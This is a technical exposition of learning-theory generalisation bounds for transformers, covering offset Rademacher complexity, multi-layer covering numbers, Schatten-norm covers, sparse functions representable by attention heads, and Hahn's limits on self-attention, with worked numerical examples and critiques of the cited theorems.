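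Suppose the labels come from a normal distribution with variance 1, the model predicts a constant c, and the loss is (y − c)². Training picks the sample average, while the best constant is the true mean. With m = 10,000 labels, the training loss of the true mean typically differs from its expected loss by about 0.014. But the expected loss of the sample average exceeds that of the true mean by only 1/m = 0.0001 on average. Random variation in the sample shifts the training losses of both constants by nearly the same amount, so most of it cancels when the two losses are compared.

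Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, aim for this faster rate of 1/m. Their tool is the offset Rademacher complexity, which Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan introduced in 2015. For a class 𝒢 of functions g and a number β > 0, it is

Rad_off(𝒢, β) = E sup_g (1/m) Σ_i [ ξ_i g(x_i) − β g(x_i)² ],

with random signs ξ_i as before. In the application, g(x) is the difference between the expected losses of f and of the best function f* at the input x. The new term is the penalty βg². A function that differs a lot from f* has more room to follow the random signs, but now pays for it.

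With N functions of typical size a, the signs can gain at most about a√(2 log N/m), and the penalty costs βa². The difference is largest at an intermediate value of a, where it equals

log N / (2βm).

The ordinary complexity gives the square root of log N/m, and the offset complexity gives log N/m itself. From this Li and colleagues derive, in their Corollary 4.5, that for any δ > 0

expected excess risk ≤ (2M/m) · (1 + log N(δ)) + 8κδ + approximation error.

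Here δ is the scale of the cover, κ bounds how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and M bounds the size of the loss differences. The approximation error is the excess risk of the best transformer in the class.

### What rate the covers give

The factor 1/m in front does not settle the rate, because log N(δ) grows as δ shrinks, and δ has to shrink too. For a norm-based cover, log N(δ) = C/δ². The sum 2MC/(mδ²) + 8κδ is smallest at δ = (MC/(2κm))^(1/3), where it equals

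12κ · (MC/(2κm))^(1/3).

This is of order m^(−1/3), which is slower than the ordinary 1/√m, so halving the bound takes eight times the data instead of four. Some of the slowdown comes from the crude rounding term 8κδ. But even if that term were proportional to δ², as it might be with a squared loss, the best choice of δ would only give √(C/m). This argument therefore does not give a 1/m rate from a cover of size C/δ².

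The norm-based theorem of Li and colleagues, Theorem 5.3, nevertheless appears to give 1/m. In place of log N(δ) it has log((γ + η)³/δ²), where γ and η are built from the weight norms. But (γ + η)³/δ² is already the logarithm of the covering number, because the proof adds up log-covering numbers of the form C/δ², so the theorem takes the logarithm twice. If (γ + η)³ = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the value in the corollary should be 10 million, but the theorem uses 16. Without the extra logarithm, the theorem gives m^(−1/3).

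Rank-based covers do better, because with log N(δ) = a·log(b/δ) and δ of order a/m, the corollary gives an excess risk of order a·log(m/a)/m, which is 1/m up to a logarithm. Theorem 5.8, the rank-based bound for several layers, has this form, with only one logarithm. However, it uses the cover from Truong's first version, which has r where it should have r(d + k − r). For d = k = 768 and r = 64, this makes the count 1,472 times too small. Correcting this doesn't change the rate, but it raises the number of sequences needed by roughly that factor. The single-layer rank theorem in the appendix also has the extra logarithm.

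The next table compares the corrected rank-based bound with the slower route, in which the excess risk is at most twice the largest gap. Only W_QK varies, with rank 64 and d = 768, and every other constant is 1, which makes M = 4:

| Number of sequences m | Excess risk from the gap bound | Excess risk from Corollary 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.05 | 3.4 |
| 10 million | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 100 million | 0.13 | 0.07 |
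| 1 billion | 0.042 | 0.009 |

The faster rate wins only when m is far above the parameter count of 94,208.

### Which losses allow 1/m

The corollary also needs a condition on the loss that Li and colleagues omit. Older proofs of fast rates assume the Bernstein condition, that the variance of the loss difference between f and f* is at most a constant times its mean. Li and colleagues present the offset complexity as a way to avoid this assumption, and they list the absolute loss |y − f(x)| among the losses their theorems cover.

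A simple example contradicts this. Suppose all input sequences are identical, so that a head can only learn a constant c between −1 and 1. Let the label be 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/(2√m) and 0 otherwise. Under the absolute loss the best constant is c = 1, and c = 0 is worse by 1/√m. Training picks whichever label is more common in the sample. The expected surplus of ones is about one standard deviation, so zeros are more common, and training picks c = 0, with probability about 16%. The expected excess risk is then about 0.16/√m. For m = 100 million that is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the corollary's upper bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

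The proof goes wrong when it replaces the loss on the actual labels with the expected loss given the input. This removes the label noise, which in the example makes training choose the wrong constant. The proof also assumes that the loss difference g is never negative, but f* is only the best function in the class on average, and another function may do better on a particular input. The squared loss behaves differently because it is curved. Near the best prediction, a small difference in expected loss means a small difference in prediction, and so a small variance. This is why the sample average achieved a rate of 1/m above. The same rate is therefore plausible for transformers with the squared loss when the class contains the best possible predictor and m is well above the parameter count.

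### A hidden factor of √T

The constant M in the single-layer bounds of Li and colleagues contains B_X, a limit on the spectral norm of the whole T × d input matrix. Edelman and colleagues use the same symbol for the length of the longest token. For T tokens of length 1 in d dimensions, the spectral norm is at least √(T/d) and can be as large as √T. With d = 768 and a million tokens, it lies between 36 and 1,000. In the single-layer case M grows like √T, although the bounds are described as depending on the parameter norms "rather than the sequence length".

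This is easy to repair. The proof bounds the length of the head's output by the spectral norm of X times the Euclidean length of the attention weights. But a weighted average of the tokens is at most as long as the longest token, as in Lemma 4.3, so the longest token's length can replace the spectral norm in M. The bound for several layers avoids the problem in M because normalisation limits the length of the last layer's output.

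Truong's analysis of how sensitive the softmax is to W_QK has a similar term, where the squared spectral norm of X can be as large as T. This factor would multiply the bound in a norm-based cover, but in a cover that counts parameters it would be inside the logarithm and add a term of order log T.

The input norm also determines the rate when Li and colleagues drop the assumption of bounded inputs. They assume instead that an input's size exceeds x with probability at most of order x^(−β), for some β > 2, and truncate inputs at size R. Truncation adds an error of order R^(2−β), while M grows in proportion to R, so the main term is of order R/m. Setting R = m^(1/(β−1)) balances the two terms and gives the excess risk they report, of order m^(−(β−2)/(β−1)). This rate is again 1/√m for β = 3, and it approaches 1/m only as β becomes large.

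## What happens with many layers

BERT-base has twelve attention layers. A cover for the whole network needs an approximate version of every matrix in it, and a small error in the first layer passes through the other eleven before it reaches the prediction. If each layer magnifies the error, the cover for the first layer has to be that much finer.

### Following an error to the output

Edelman and colleagues analyse a stack of layers that each take T token vectors of length at most 1. Each layer multiplies the tokens by W_V, takes their attention-weighted averages and shortens any result longer than 1 to length 1. It then applies σ, multiplies by W_C and shortens the results in the same way.

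Replace every matrix with its nearest representative from a cover. Within one layer, let ε_QK, ε_V and ε_C be the largest errors this causes when W_QK, W_V and W_C act on a token. Let η be the largest distance that any token entering the layer has already moved, because of changes in earlier layers. Lemma A.15 of Edelman and colleagues shows that no token leaving the layer has moved by more than

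If the input to a layer has error at most η, its output has error at most K·η + e, where K = L_σ B_C B_V (1 + 4B_QK) and e = ε_C + L_σ B_C ε_V + 2L_σ B_C B_V ε_QK.

B_C, B_V and B_QK are upper bounds on the spectral norms of the three matrices. K is a Lipschitz constant with respect to the input, where the distance between two inputs is the largest distance between corresponding tokens. Its factor of 4 is the softmax Lipschitz constant, 2, multiplied by 2 because each score depends on two tokens. Using the sharp softmax constant, 1, would reduce the 4 to 2.

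With three layers, the first layer's own error e₁ reaches the output as K²e₁, the second layer's as K·e₂, and the third layer's as e₃. With L layers, e_i arrives multiplied by α_i = K^(L−i), and the prediction changes by at most

ε_w + B_w Σ_i α_i e_i,

where B_w limits the length of the final vector w and ε_w is the error in covering it.

If the norms differ between layers, α_i is the product of the K's of all the layers after layer i, as Trauger and Tewari define it. In the first version of their paper, Edelman and colleagues instead multiplied the K's of the layers before layer i. This looks like a slip in the index, since an error cannot pass through earlier layers. It makes no difference when all layers have the same limits.

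### Adding up the covers

The covers of two layers combine by pairing, like those of scores and values, so the logarithms of their sizes add up.

The covers of Edelman and colleagues are accurate only at given points, and the points that reach layer 2 depend on which member of the layer 1 cover replaces layer 1. Edelman and colleagues therefore build a separate cover of layer 2 for each member. This does not loosen the bound, because the same size limit holds for each cover. The covers of Trauger and Tewari are accurate at every vector of bounded length, so one cover per layer is enough.

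What remains is to divide the allowed error between the layers. Suppose that covering a matrix to accuracy δ costs C/δ², as it does for norm-based covers. The optimisation that split the error between scores and values in a single head now gives, for one matrix per layer and B_w = 1,

log N(ε) ≤ C · (Σ_i α_i^(2/3))³ / ε².

Theorem 4.7 of Edelman and colleagues states the result for the whole network in a compressed form:

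log N(ε) ≲ (C₂L_σ)^(O(L)) · B_X² B_w² C₂,₁² / ε² · log(dmT).

Here C₂ bounds every spectral norm, C₂,₁ bounds every (2,1)-norm, and the exponent O(L) is at most a constant times L. Theorem 4.2 of Trauger and Tewari keeps the constants and applies to any linear cover of size C/δ². With their own covers, log(dmT) becomes log(2dk + 1), but each layer still contributes the factor L_σB_CB_V(1 + 4B_QK).

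If every norm is 1, K is 5. In a twelve-layer network, the eleven later layers then multiply the first layer's error by 5¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁷. The log-covering number contains the square of this factor, about 2.4 × 10¹⁵.

The table shows the number of training sequences at which the bound on the gap falls below 1. It assumes d = k = 768, a (1,1)-norm of 1 for every matrix and the covers of Trauger and Tewari, and it leaves out the constants from Dudley's integral and the loss. The column for K = 1 shows the cost of adding up the covers alone, with no growth of errors:

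| Layers | K = 1 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 7,640 | 47,900 |
| 6 | 160,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 12 | 1.2 million | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Without growth, the requirement rises roughly like L³, and the bound on the gap like L^(3/2).

The table multiplies the first layer's terms for W_V and W_C by α₁, as the proof of Theorem 4.2 does. The theorem's printed formula omits this factor, so it gives smaller numbers. For twelve layers with K = 5, including the factor makes the log-covering number about four times as large.

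### Why the tokens must stay short

The two shortening steps in each layer are the modified layer normalisation that earlier served to keep token lengths bounded. Without them, a token could become L_σB_CB_V times as long in every layer. Long tokens also make attention more sensitive. For tokens of length up to B_X, the factor is

K = L_σ B_C B_V (1 + 4B_X² B_QK).

Suppose B_V = 2 and all other norms are 1. With normalisation, K is 10 in every layer, and the first layer's error grows by a factor of 10¹¹ over the next eleven layers. Without normalisation, the token length doubles from layer to layer, K roughly quadruples each time, and the error grows by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁹. Edelman and colleagues mention in a footnote that their results would still hold without normalisation, but with a worse dependence on the spectral norms.

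Residual connections increase K by at most 1. Edelman and colleagues describe the effect on their bounds as a constant factor, but the factor applies once per layer. In a twelve-layer network, raising K from 5 to 6 makes α₁ about 7 times as large and the log-covering number about 46 times as large.

Using several heads per layer increases the bound on K. If twelve heads each have norms of 1 and the layer adds their outputs, the bound is 60 instead of 5. Trauger and Tewari's multi-layer method has a dependence of H^1.5 on the number of heads H. That factor accounts for the sizes of the covers, but every later layer also multiplies the error by another factor of H.

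### Do spectral norms of 1 avoid the exponential?

The bound in Edelman and colleagues' Theorem A.17 still depends exponentially on depth when C₂ = L_σ = 1, because it contains the K's themselves, and K is then 5. Their Theorem 4.7 simplifies this bound, and its factor (C₂L_σ)^(O(L)) is 1 in the same case. This seems to confirm their remark that the exponential dependence disappears if all spectral norms are at most 1 and σ changes by at most 1 per unit of input. But Theorem 4.7 is a fair summary of Theorem A.17 only when C₂L_σ is clearly larger than 1.

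Theorem A.17 avoids the exponential only if K is at most 1, for example with B_V = 1/5 and the other norms equal to 1. Such a network is of little use because every layer makes its tokens at least five times shorter, so after twelve layers they have a length of at most 4 × 10⁻⁹. A noticeable prediction then requires a very large w, which puts the exponential back into the bound through B_w.

The remark is still correct for this architecture, but proving it requires a different argument. When W_QK has spectral norm at most 1 and no token vector has norm above 1, all scores lie between −1 and 1. Each token then receives at least e⁻²/T of the attention, so the plain average of all the tokens makes up at least e⁻², or about 13.5%, of every output. Because this part is the same at every position, two outputs can differ by at most 86.5% of the largest distance between two inputs. The other steps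 in the layer never move two tokens further apart, so the tokens get closer together from layer to layer.

As they do, errors grow less. Moving attention between tokens that are nearly alike changes little, and the radius R of the smallest ball around the value vectors can replace their length in the bound. With the sharp softmax constant, K becomes 1 + 2R. R is at most 1, and at most 1/√2 of the largest distance between two tokens. The table gives the resulting limits on α₁, the growth of an error made in the first layer:

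| Layers | Theorem A.17 (K = 5) | Sharp softmax constant (K = 3) | Tokens drawing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 243 | 156 |
| 12 | 4.9 × 10⁷ | 177,000 | 5,950 |
| 24 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.4 × 10¹⁰ | 83,000 |

The last column never exceeds about 154,000, however deep the network is. The log-covering number then grows only like L³.

The same property limits what the network can do. No two tokens are more than 0.35 apart after twelve layers, or more than 0.0014 apart after fifty, so the network has nearly lost the differences between them. Residual connections prevent this by carrying each token forward, but the argument then fails. It also fails if norms exceed 1, and errors can then grow exponentially. For example, if all tokens are equal and W_V doubles every vector, each layer doubles the tokens until they reach length 1, and a change of 0.0001 after the first layer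 becomes a change of 0.2 after the twelfth.

### Splitting a matrix by its singular values

The exponential factor enlarges the bound so much because the logarithm of the size of a norm-based cover grows like one over the square of the accuracy. If the cover of layer 1 has to be α₁ times finer, that logarithm becomes α₁² times as large. With a parameter-counting cover, α₁ appears only inside a logarithm. Sakai and Imaizumi use both kinds of cover within the same matrix, with a technique that Ledent, Alves and Lei developed for feedforward and convolutional networks.

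A threshold τ splits the singular value decomposition of the matrix into two parts. The part with singular values above τ has low rank, so counting its free parameters gives a small cover, as in Truong's bound for a single layer. The part below τ may have high rank, but its singular values are small, so a norm-based cover of it is also small.

As an example, take a 768 × 768 matrix whose singular values are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/768, acting on tokens of length at most 1. The table gives the log-covering numbers without logarithms and constants:

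| Accuracy | Norm-based cover only | Counting only | Split at the best threshold | Singular values above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 126,000 | 1.18 million | 21,000 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 12.6 million | 1.18 million | 206,000 | 70 |
| 0.001 | 1.26 billion | 1.18 million | 1.17 million | 707 |

The split is far cheaper at coarse accuracy. At fine accuracy it amounts to counting almost everything.

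To express this in a formula, Sakai and Imaizumi measure a matrix by

S_p = Σ_j σ_j^p,

where the σ_j are its singular values and the Schatten index p lies between 0 and 2. At p = 2, S_p is the square of the Frobenius norm. At p = 0 every non-zero singular value counts as 1, so S_p is the rank. For singular values 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, S_p is 4 at p = 0, 1.61 at p = 1 and 1.26 at p = 2. Small singular values count fully at p = 0 and hardly at all at p = 2.

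For a d × d matrix, at most S_p/τ^p singular values can exceed τ, since each of them contributes more than τ^p to the sum. Covering the part above the threshold therefore costs about 2d·S_p/τ^p. The part below has a squared Frobenius norm of at most τ²d, and covering it to accuracy δ costs about τ²d²/δ². The two costs are equal at the best threshold, up to a constant factor, and the total is of order

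(d·S_p)^(2/(p+2)) · (d/δ)^(2p/(p+2)).

The exponent of 1/δ is 1 at p = 2, 2/3 at p = 1 and 0 at p = 0. Since layer i needs an accuracy of about ε/K^(L−i), this exponent determines how much of the exponential factor K^L remains. The bound on the generalisation gap contains the square root of the log covering number, so K^L becomes K^(L/2) at p = 2 and K^(L/3) at p = 1. At p = 0 the factor disappears, apart from a logarithm.

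### Choosing the index after training

The main result, Theorem 3.1 of Sakai and Imaizumi, covers stacks of single-head layers with the same normalisation as before and a limit on every spectral norm. The leading term of its bound on the gap is

√(log(mT)/m) · Σ S_p^(1/(p+2)) · K^(Lp/(p+2)) · L^(p/(p+2)) · d^((p+1)/(p+2)),

where the sum runs over the query-key, value and feedforward matrices of all layers. Each matrix has its own p, and one may choose it after looking at the trained weights. The log(mT) remains because the covers have to be accurate at every token in the sample.

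Choosing p after training requires an extra step, because a bound normally holds only for a class fixed before seeing the data. Sakai and Imaizumi set up a grid of values of p for every matrix and divide the possible values of S_p into ranges, each twice as wide as the one before. They prove a bound for every combination and divide the allowed failure probability among them, so that all the bounds hold at once. One of these bounds then applies to whatever matrices training produces. This adds a term to the bound of order √(L·log(L + log d)/m), which is about 0.006 for twelve layers, d = 768 and a million sequences.

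To compare their result with the older bounds, Sakai and Imaizumi use a version with one p for all matrices, fixed in advance. The table gives the factor in front of 1/√m, without logarithms and constants, and its value for L = 12, d = 768 and K = 5:

| Limit on every matrix | Sakai and Imaizumi | Edelman and colleagues | Trauger and Tewari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank at most r = 64 | √(rLd) = 768 | K^L L^(3/2) √(rd) = 2.2 × 10¹² | K^L L^(3/2) √r·d = 6.2 × 10¹³ |
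| Frobenius norm at most F = 8 | √F·K^(L/2)·L·d^(3/4) = 7.7 × 10⁷ | F·K^L L^(3/2) √d = 2.2 × 10¹² | F·K^L L^(3/2)·d = 6.2 × 10¹³ |
| Spectral norm only | √L·d = 2,660 | K^L L^(3/2)·d = 7.8 × 10¹² | K^L L^(3/2) d^(3/2) = 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The comparison can overstate the older bounds, because it replaces their (2,1)- and (1,1)-norms with the largest values possible under each limit. For example, a matrix with a single non-zero column has a (2,1)-norm equal to its Frobenius norm, which is √d times smaller than the table assumes. With a Frobenius limit, the new bound also grows faster with the width, like d^(3/4) instead of √d. But adjusting for these differences does not offset a factor of 5¹².

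The new bound still depends on depth more than the table suggests. The cover for matrices of rank r and spectral norm at most B, Proposition C.2 of Sakai and Imaizumi, has a log-covering number of up to

2dr · log(8B√r/δ + 1).

With δ = ε/K^(L−i), the logarithm contains the term (L − i)·log K. The simplified theorems suppress this term along with other logarithms, but it grows linearly with depth. Including it makes the rank bound in the table grow like L instead of √L. For twelve layers and K = 5, the bound becomes about 3 times larger.

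The theorem that lets p vary adds the square roots of the layers' terms, whereas the fixed-p version takes the square root of their sum. This multiplies the bound by another factor of √L at p = 0. With both corrections, the bound grows like L^(3/2), as the norm-based bounds would if K were 1.

### The test on small BERT models

Sakai and Imaizumi applied their bound to the BERT Miniatures, a set of BERT models of different depths and widths that Turc and colleagues released in 2019. They adapted the leading factors of their bound and the (2,1)-norm bound to BERT's architecture and computed both from the trained weights. They then divided each factor by its value for the smallest model in the comparison, so the results show how the factors grow, not their absolute sizes. Their factor grew more slowly than the (2,1)-norm factor with both depth and width.

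The best index was p = 0 for every matrix in every layer and head of every model. The test therefore gives no evidence that adapting p to the trained weights helps in practice. Sakai and Imaizumi construct an artificial example, a matrix whose j-th singular value decays like a power of j, in which a p between 0 and 2 is best.

The best choice is p = 0 partly because BERT's head dimension of 64 already limits the rank of the query-key matrices. The feedforward matrices have no such limit and their singular values decay slowly, but for them the factors in K, L and d outweigh any reduction from a positive p. The table of singular values above shows the same effect. When the required accuracy is very fine, as it is in the early layers of a deep network, it is best to count nearly all the singular values.

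At p = 0 the bound is close to a parameter count. Summing rank × (rows + columns) over all the attention and feedforward matrices in BERT-base gives about 99 million, compared with 110 million parameters in the whole model.

Sakai and Imaizumi call their own absolute bounds "likely to be numerically vacuous" at these scales, particularly because the constants from the spectral norms may be large. Their theorem also does not cover residual connections, multiple heads or ordinary layer normalisation, all of which BERT has. The bounds could not be compared with actual generalisation gaps in the test, because the released models come without their training losses.

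## Which functions a small-norm attention head can represent

The bounds so far show that attention heads with small weights form a small class, but not that the class contains anything worth learning. For example, the class whose only member outputs 0 for every input has a covering number of 1 and the smallest possible generalisation gap, yet it is useless. Edelman and colleagues therefore prove that the class of small-weight heads contains s-sparse functions, which depend on only s of the T inputs. They call this combination of low capacity and the ability to represent sparse functions sparse variable creation. The head selects a few relevant positions from a long input, and a small feedforward network turns them into a new variable for later layers to use.

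### The AND of three bits

Suppose the input is a string of T bits and the label is 1 exactly when the bits at positions 4, 90 and 700 are all 1. Each token is the sum of two unit vectors, e₀ or e₁ for the bit's value and v_t for its position t. Assume for now that all these vectors are orthogonal.

The prediction comes from the [CLS] position. We choose W_QK so that the [CLS] token compares every other token with the query vector

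q = c·(v₄ + v₉₀ + v₇₀₀).

The three relevant tokens then get the score c and all the others get 0, whatever the bits are. The value matrix keeps only the component along e₁, which is the bit itself. The head's output is therefore a weighted average of the bits, and the share of the attention that leaks to irrelevant positions is

λ = (T − 3) / (3e^c + T − 3).

Irrelevant bits can add anything between 0 and λ to the output. With 10% leakage, the output falls into one of four separate ranges:

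| Ones among the three bits | Output | AND | OR | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.8 gives AND, 0.2 gives OR, and 0.5 gives majority. Parity, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd, needs more than one threshold.

Leakage of 10% requires e^c = 3(T − 3), so c = 8.0 at T = 1,000 and c = 14.9 at T = 1,000,000. Tolerating more leakage lowers the required c only slightly. The AND of s bits works as long as the leakage λ is below 1/(s + 1), which is equivalent to c > log(T − s). This threshold is still 6.9 at T = 1,000 and 13.8 at T = 1,000,000, so c has to grow like log T.

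### Position vectors that are only nearly orthogonal

Nearly orthogonal position vectors, like the random codes described earlier, need a much smaller embedding dimension than exactly orthogonal ones. For T positions and inner products of at most Δ, the required dimension is of order log T/Δ². For example, d = 5,527 is enough for a million positions and Δ = 0.1.

The proof of Edelman and colleagues uses the same query vector in this case, but skips a step by treating the relevant scores as equal. The inner products between relevant positions make them differ. Suppose v₄ has inner product 0.1 with both v₉₀ and v₇₀₀, and v₉₀ and v₇₀₀ have inner product −0.1 with each other. The scores are then 1.2c, c and c. At c = 14.9, position 4 gets about 20 times as much attention as either of the others, whose bits count for about 5% each, too little to distinguish from the leakage.

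We can fix this by giving the three position vectors in q slightly different coefficients, chosen so that all three scores equal c. The coefficients solve three linear equations in three unknowns, which have a solution if Δ is small. With Δ = 0.1, irrelevant tokens can then score up to 0.375c, so c has to be 1.6 times as large to keep the same leakage. In general, this works for Δ < 1/(2s − 1), so the required dimension grows like s² log T.

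If the model trains its position vectors, the construction is simpler still. The relevant positions all get the same vector and the others get the zero vector, so the scores are exactly c and 0. Trained position vectors brought a factor of T into the covering bound when each could have length 1, but here only three are non-zero. If the absolute values of all entries in the table of position vectors sum to at most S, Maurey's argument bounds the table's log-covering number at accuracy ε by (S²/ε²)·log(2dT + 1), which is again logarithmic in T.

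### Proposition 5.1

Edelman and colleagues state the general result in three cases. A function of s bits is symmetric if it depends only on how many of the bits are 1. A symmetric function is monotone if it never decreases as that number grows. AND, OR and majority are symmetric and monotone, while parity is symmetric but not monotone.

| Functions of s given positions | Network | Attention weights (Frobenius norms) | Feedforward weights |
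|---|---|---|---|
| One particular monotone symmetric function, approximately | Head alone | W_Q of order log(Ts); W_K, W_V and W_C of order s | none |
| Every symmetric function, exactly | Head and feedforward network | same | polynomial in s |
| Every function, exactly | Heads and feedforward network | same | 2^s times a polynomial in s |

The "particular" function in the top row is the average of the relevant bits, up to scaling. Applying a threshold to this average gives AND and OR, as Edelman and colleagues pointed out in the first version of the paper.

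The feedforward network achieves exact results by ignoring the leakage. Write (z)₊ for the larger of z and 0, which is the ReLU function. The combination

(u + 2)₊ − (u + 1)₊ − (u − 1)₊ + (u − 2)₊, with u = (x − a)/0.05,

is a bump with a flat top. It equals 1 when x is within 0.05 of a, and 0 when x is more than 0.1 away. The bumps at a = 0.35 and a = 0.95 add up to the parity of the three bits, because each range in the table of outputs lies either entirely on the flat top of a bump or entirely outside it. Eight ReLU units are enough for all 2^T inputs.

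An average cannot represent "bit 4 is 1 and bit 90 is 0", because the average of the two bits is the same whichever one is 1. For general functions, Edelman and colleagues use s heads, each of which selects one position. The feedforward network then receives close approximations of the s bits and stores the function's value for each of the 2^s patterns. Its two hidden layers have 4s·2^s and 2·2^s units, which is 96 and 16 for s = 3. For s = 20, the larger layer has about 84 million units.

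One head can also do this if its scores differ. Adding log 4 to one relevant score and log 2 to another makes the three relevant attention weights proportional to 4, 2 and 1. Apart from leakage, the average is then a three-digit binary number divided by 7, so every pattern gives a different value. This works for leakage below 1/8, which again means c > log(T − 3). But the values get closer together as s grows, so the feedforward network needs steeper bumps.

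Edelman and colleagues also consider inputs without separate position vectors, where token t is v_t if bit t is 1 and the zero vector if it is 0. A layer can output vectors of the same kind, so its results can serve as input bits for the next layer. With s = 2, each head with its feedforward network acts as one gate in a logic circuit, such as AND, OR or NAND.

The construction extends to tokens with M possible values instead of two, but the feedforward network must store M^s patterns. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces, a table for two positions has about 900 million entries. A real language model can't learn word combinations by storing such a table, so this part of the result is best understood as describing small gates.

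### How many sequences the AND needs

Edelman and colleagues summarise the combined result by saying that sample complexity, the number of training sequences enough to guarantee good performance on new ones, grows with log T. Their bound for a single head, Corollary 4.5, grows this way when the weight norms stay fixed, but the AND head needs larger weights as the input length T increases.

If the position vectors are orthogonal and the [CLS] vector has a single non-zero entry, then W_QK has one non-zero row, the vector q, and a (2,1)-norm of √3·c, which is 13.9 for T = 1,000 and 25.8 for T = 1,000,000. The bound also requires the output to change at a limited rate, so we replace the threshold with a ramp of slope 5 that rises from 0 at 0.7 to 1 at 0.9. If we leave out constants, as we did for the toy head, the bound on the generalisation gap falls below 1 at about 300,000 sequences for T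 = 1,000 and 1.3 million for T = 1,000,000.

The number rises by a factor of about 4 while log T doubles, because the log-covering number depends on the square of the norm of W_QK. With the additional factor log(mT), the guaranteed sample size grows at a rate between (log T)² and (log T)³, which is still very mild growth for a thousandfold increase in input length.

A counting argument shows that any learner needs more examples as T grows. There are T(T − 1)(T − 2)/6 ways to choose three positions, and each yes/no label provides at most one bit of information about which choice is right. A learner that always finds the right three positions therefore needs at least 28 examples for T = 1,000 and 58 for T = 1,000,000. If the input bits are fair coin flips, the AND is 1 one time in eight, so a label carries at most 0.54 bits on average. This raises the minimums to 51 and 106. For s positions,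 the lower bound is of order s log T.

Edelman and colleagues describe their upper and lower bounds as matching in their dependence on T. Once the growth of the weights is included, the bounds match only up to a power of log T, and their values differ by a factor of thousands. Part of that difference arises because the covering bound has to hold for every head with the same norms, not only those that compute an AND. By the union bound, a learner that considered only the 166 million possible ANDs at T = 1,000 could bring the generalisation gap below 0.1 with about 1,100 examples.

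### Why s must be well below log T

A general s-sparse function needs examples for two purposes: to find the s relevant positions, and to learn the function of those s bits. There are 2^s patterns of s bits and therefore 2^(2^s) possible functions, so learning the function takes about 2^s bits of information. For T = 1,000,000 the two costs are:

| s | Bits needed to find the positions | Bits needed to learn the function |
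|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 | 8 |
| 5 | 93 | 32 |
| 7 | 127 | 128 |
| 10 | 178 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 338 | 1,048,576 |

For small s, finding the positions is harder than learning the function, so attention's mild dependence on T is valuable. From about s = 7, learning the function is the harder part. At s = 20, which is log₂ T, a learner needs about as many examples as there are tokens in a sequence. Edelman and colleagues accordingly say that their capacity bounds and constructions are meaningful together when s is much smaller than log T. Symmetric functions need far fewer examples because they have only s + 1 cases to learn, instead of 2^s.

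### What "inductive bias" can mean here

A head with small weights can also represent functions that are not sparse. If W_Q and W_K are zero, all scores are zero and the head computes the plain average of all T tokens. Edelman and colleagues use this example to explain why their result is compatible with a 2019 finding by Clark and colleagues that some attention heads in BERT attend broadly.

It also shows that the class does not simply prefer functions of fewer inputs. Measured by the norm of W_QK, the plain average is the cheapest function of all. The table shows the length of the shortest query vector that spreads 90% of the attention evenly over k chosen positions out of a million, again with orthogonal position vectors:

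| Positions selected | Length of the query vector |
|---|---|
| 3 | 26 |
| 100 | 114 |
| 10,000 | 676 |
| 500,000 | 1,099 |
| All | 0 |

Selecting an arbitrary half of the T positions requires the largest weight norm. There are about 2^T such halves, so no learner could find the right one with fewer than about T examples. Small weights therefore favour selections that are easy to describe, such as three positions or all of them. A head with a small norm can also select tokens by content, for example by averaging over every comma in a text, however many there are. Such a function can depend on every position, so it is not sparse in the sense of the theorem.

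These results describe which functions the class contains and how large their weights are, but they do not predict which function training will find. Several heads with the same weight norms, some sparse and others not, may fit the training sample perfectly, and the same generalisation bound applies to all of them. Showing that training prefers the sparse ones would require a separate argument about gradient descent. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their theory "merely shows that these solutions exist" and leave open how training finds them.

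### Hahn's limit for fixed weights

The need for growing weights is closely related to a result that Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. If a transformer's weights stay fixed while T grows, changing one input symbol changes the final output by at most a constant divided by T. As in the toy head with all norms equal to 1, fixed weights limit every token to a share of the attention of order 1/T. In the first layer, a changed symbol can greatly alter the vector at its own position, but every other position receives only a fraction of order 1/T of the change. The same argument applies in each later layer.

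In the AND head, for example, with c fixed at 8.0, the three relevant tokens receive 90% of the attention at T = 1,000 but only 0.9% at T = 1,000,000. Flipping one relevant bit therefore moves the output by 30 percentage points at the smaller T and by 0.3 at the larger.

Hahn applied the result to two formal languages. PARITY is the set of bit strings with an even number of ones, and 2DYCK is the set of correctly nested strings with two kinds of brackets. In both, changing a single symbol can change which continuations are possible. A transformer with fixed weights must therefore make nearly the same prediction for some long strings that need different predictions. On PARITY, its cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, approaches that of random guessing as the strings get longer.

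Edelman and colleagues reply that the limit disappears if the weight norms and the embedding dimension may grow like log T. Their constructions are consistent with Hahn's theorem because they use a different head for each input length. The reply is convincing for functions of a few positions, because a factor of log T is small for any practical input.

Another way to get the same effect is to leave the weights unchanged and multiply all the attention scores by log T, where T is the number of tokens. Chiang and Cholak (2022) propose this in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* for the language FIRST, which contains the strings that begin with a 1. A head that gives the first symbol a score of c and the others 0 puts an attention weight of e^c/(e^c + T − 1) on the first symbol. Scaling changes this to T^c/(T^c + T − 1), which is about 1/2 at any length for c = 1, and 99.9%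 at T = 1,000 for c = 2. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained on FIRST could fail on strings longer than those in training, and that scaling fixed this. It also helped machine translation models with longer sentences. Scaling does not make the covering bound smaller, because it also multiplies errors in W_QK by log T.

PARITY is a harder case because it depends on every symbol, and larger weights make attention focus on fewer of them. Hahn proved that under hard attention, the extreme case in which each head attends only to the highest-scoring token, no transformer with a fixed depth and number of heads recognises PARITY, however large its weights are.

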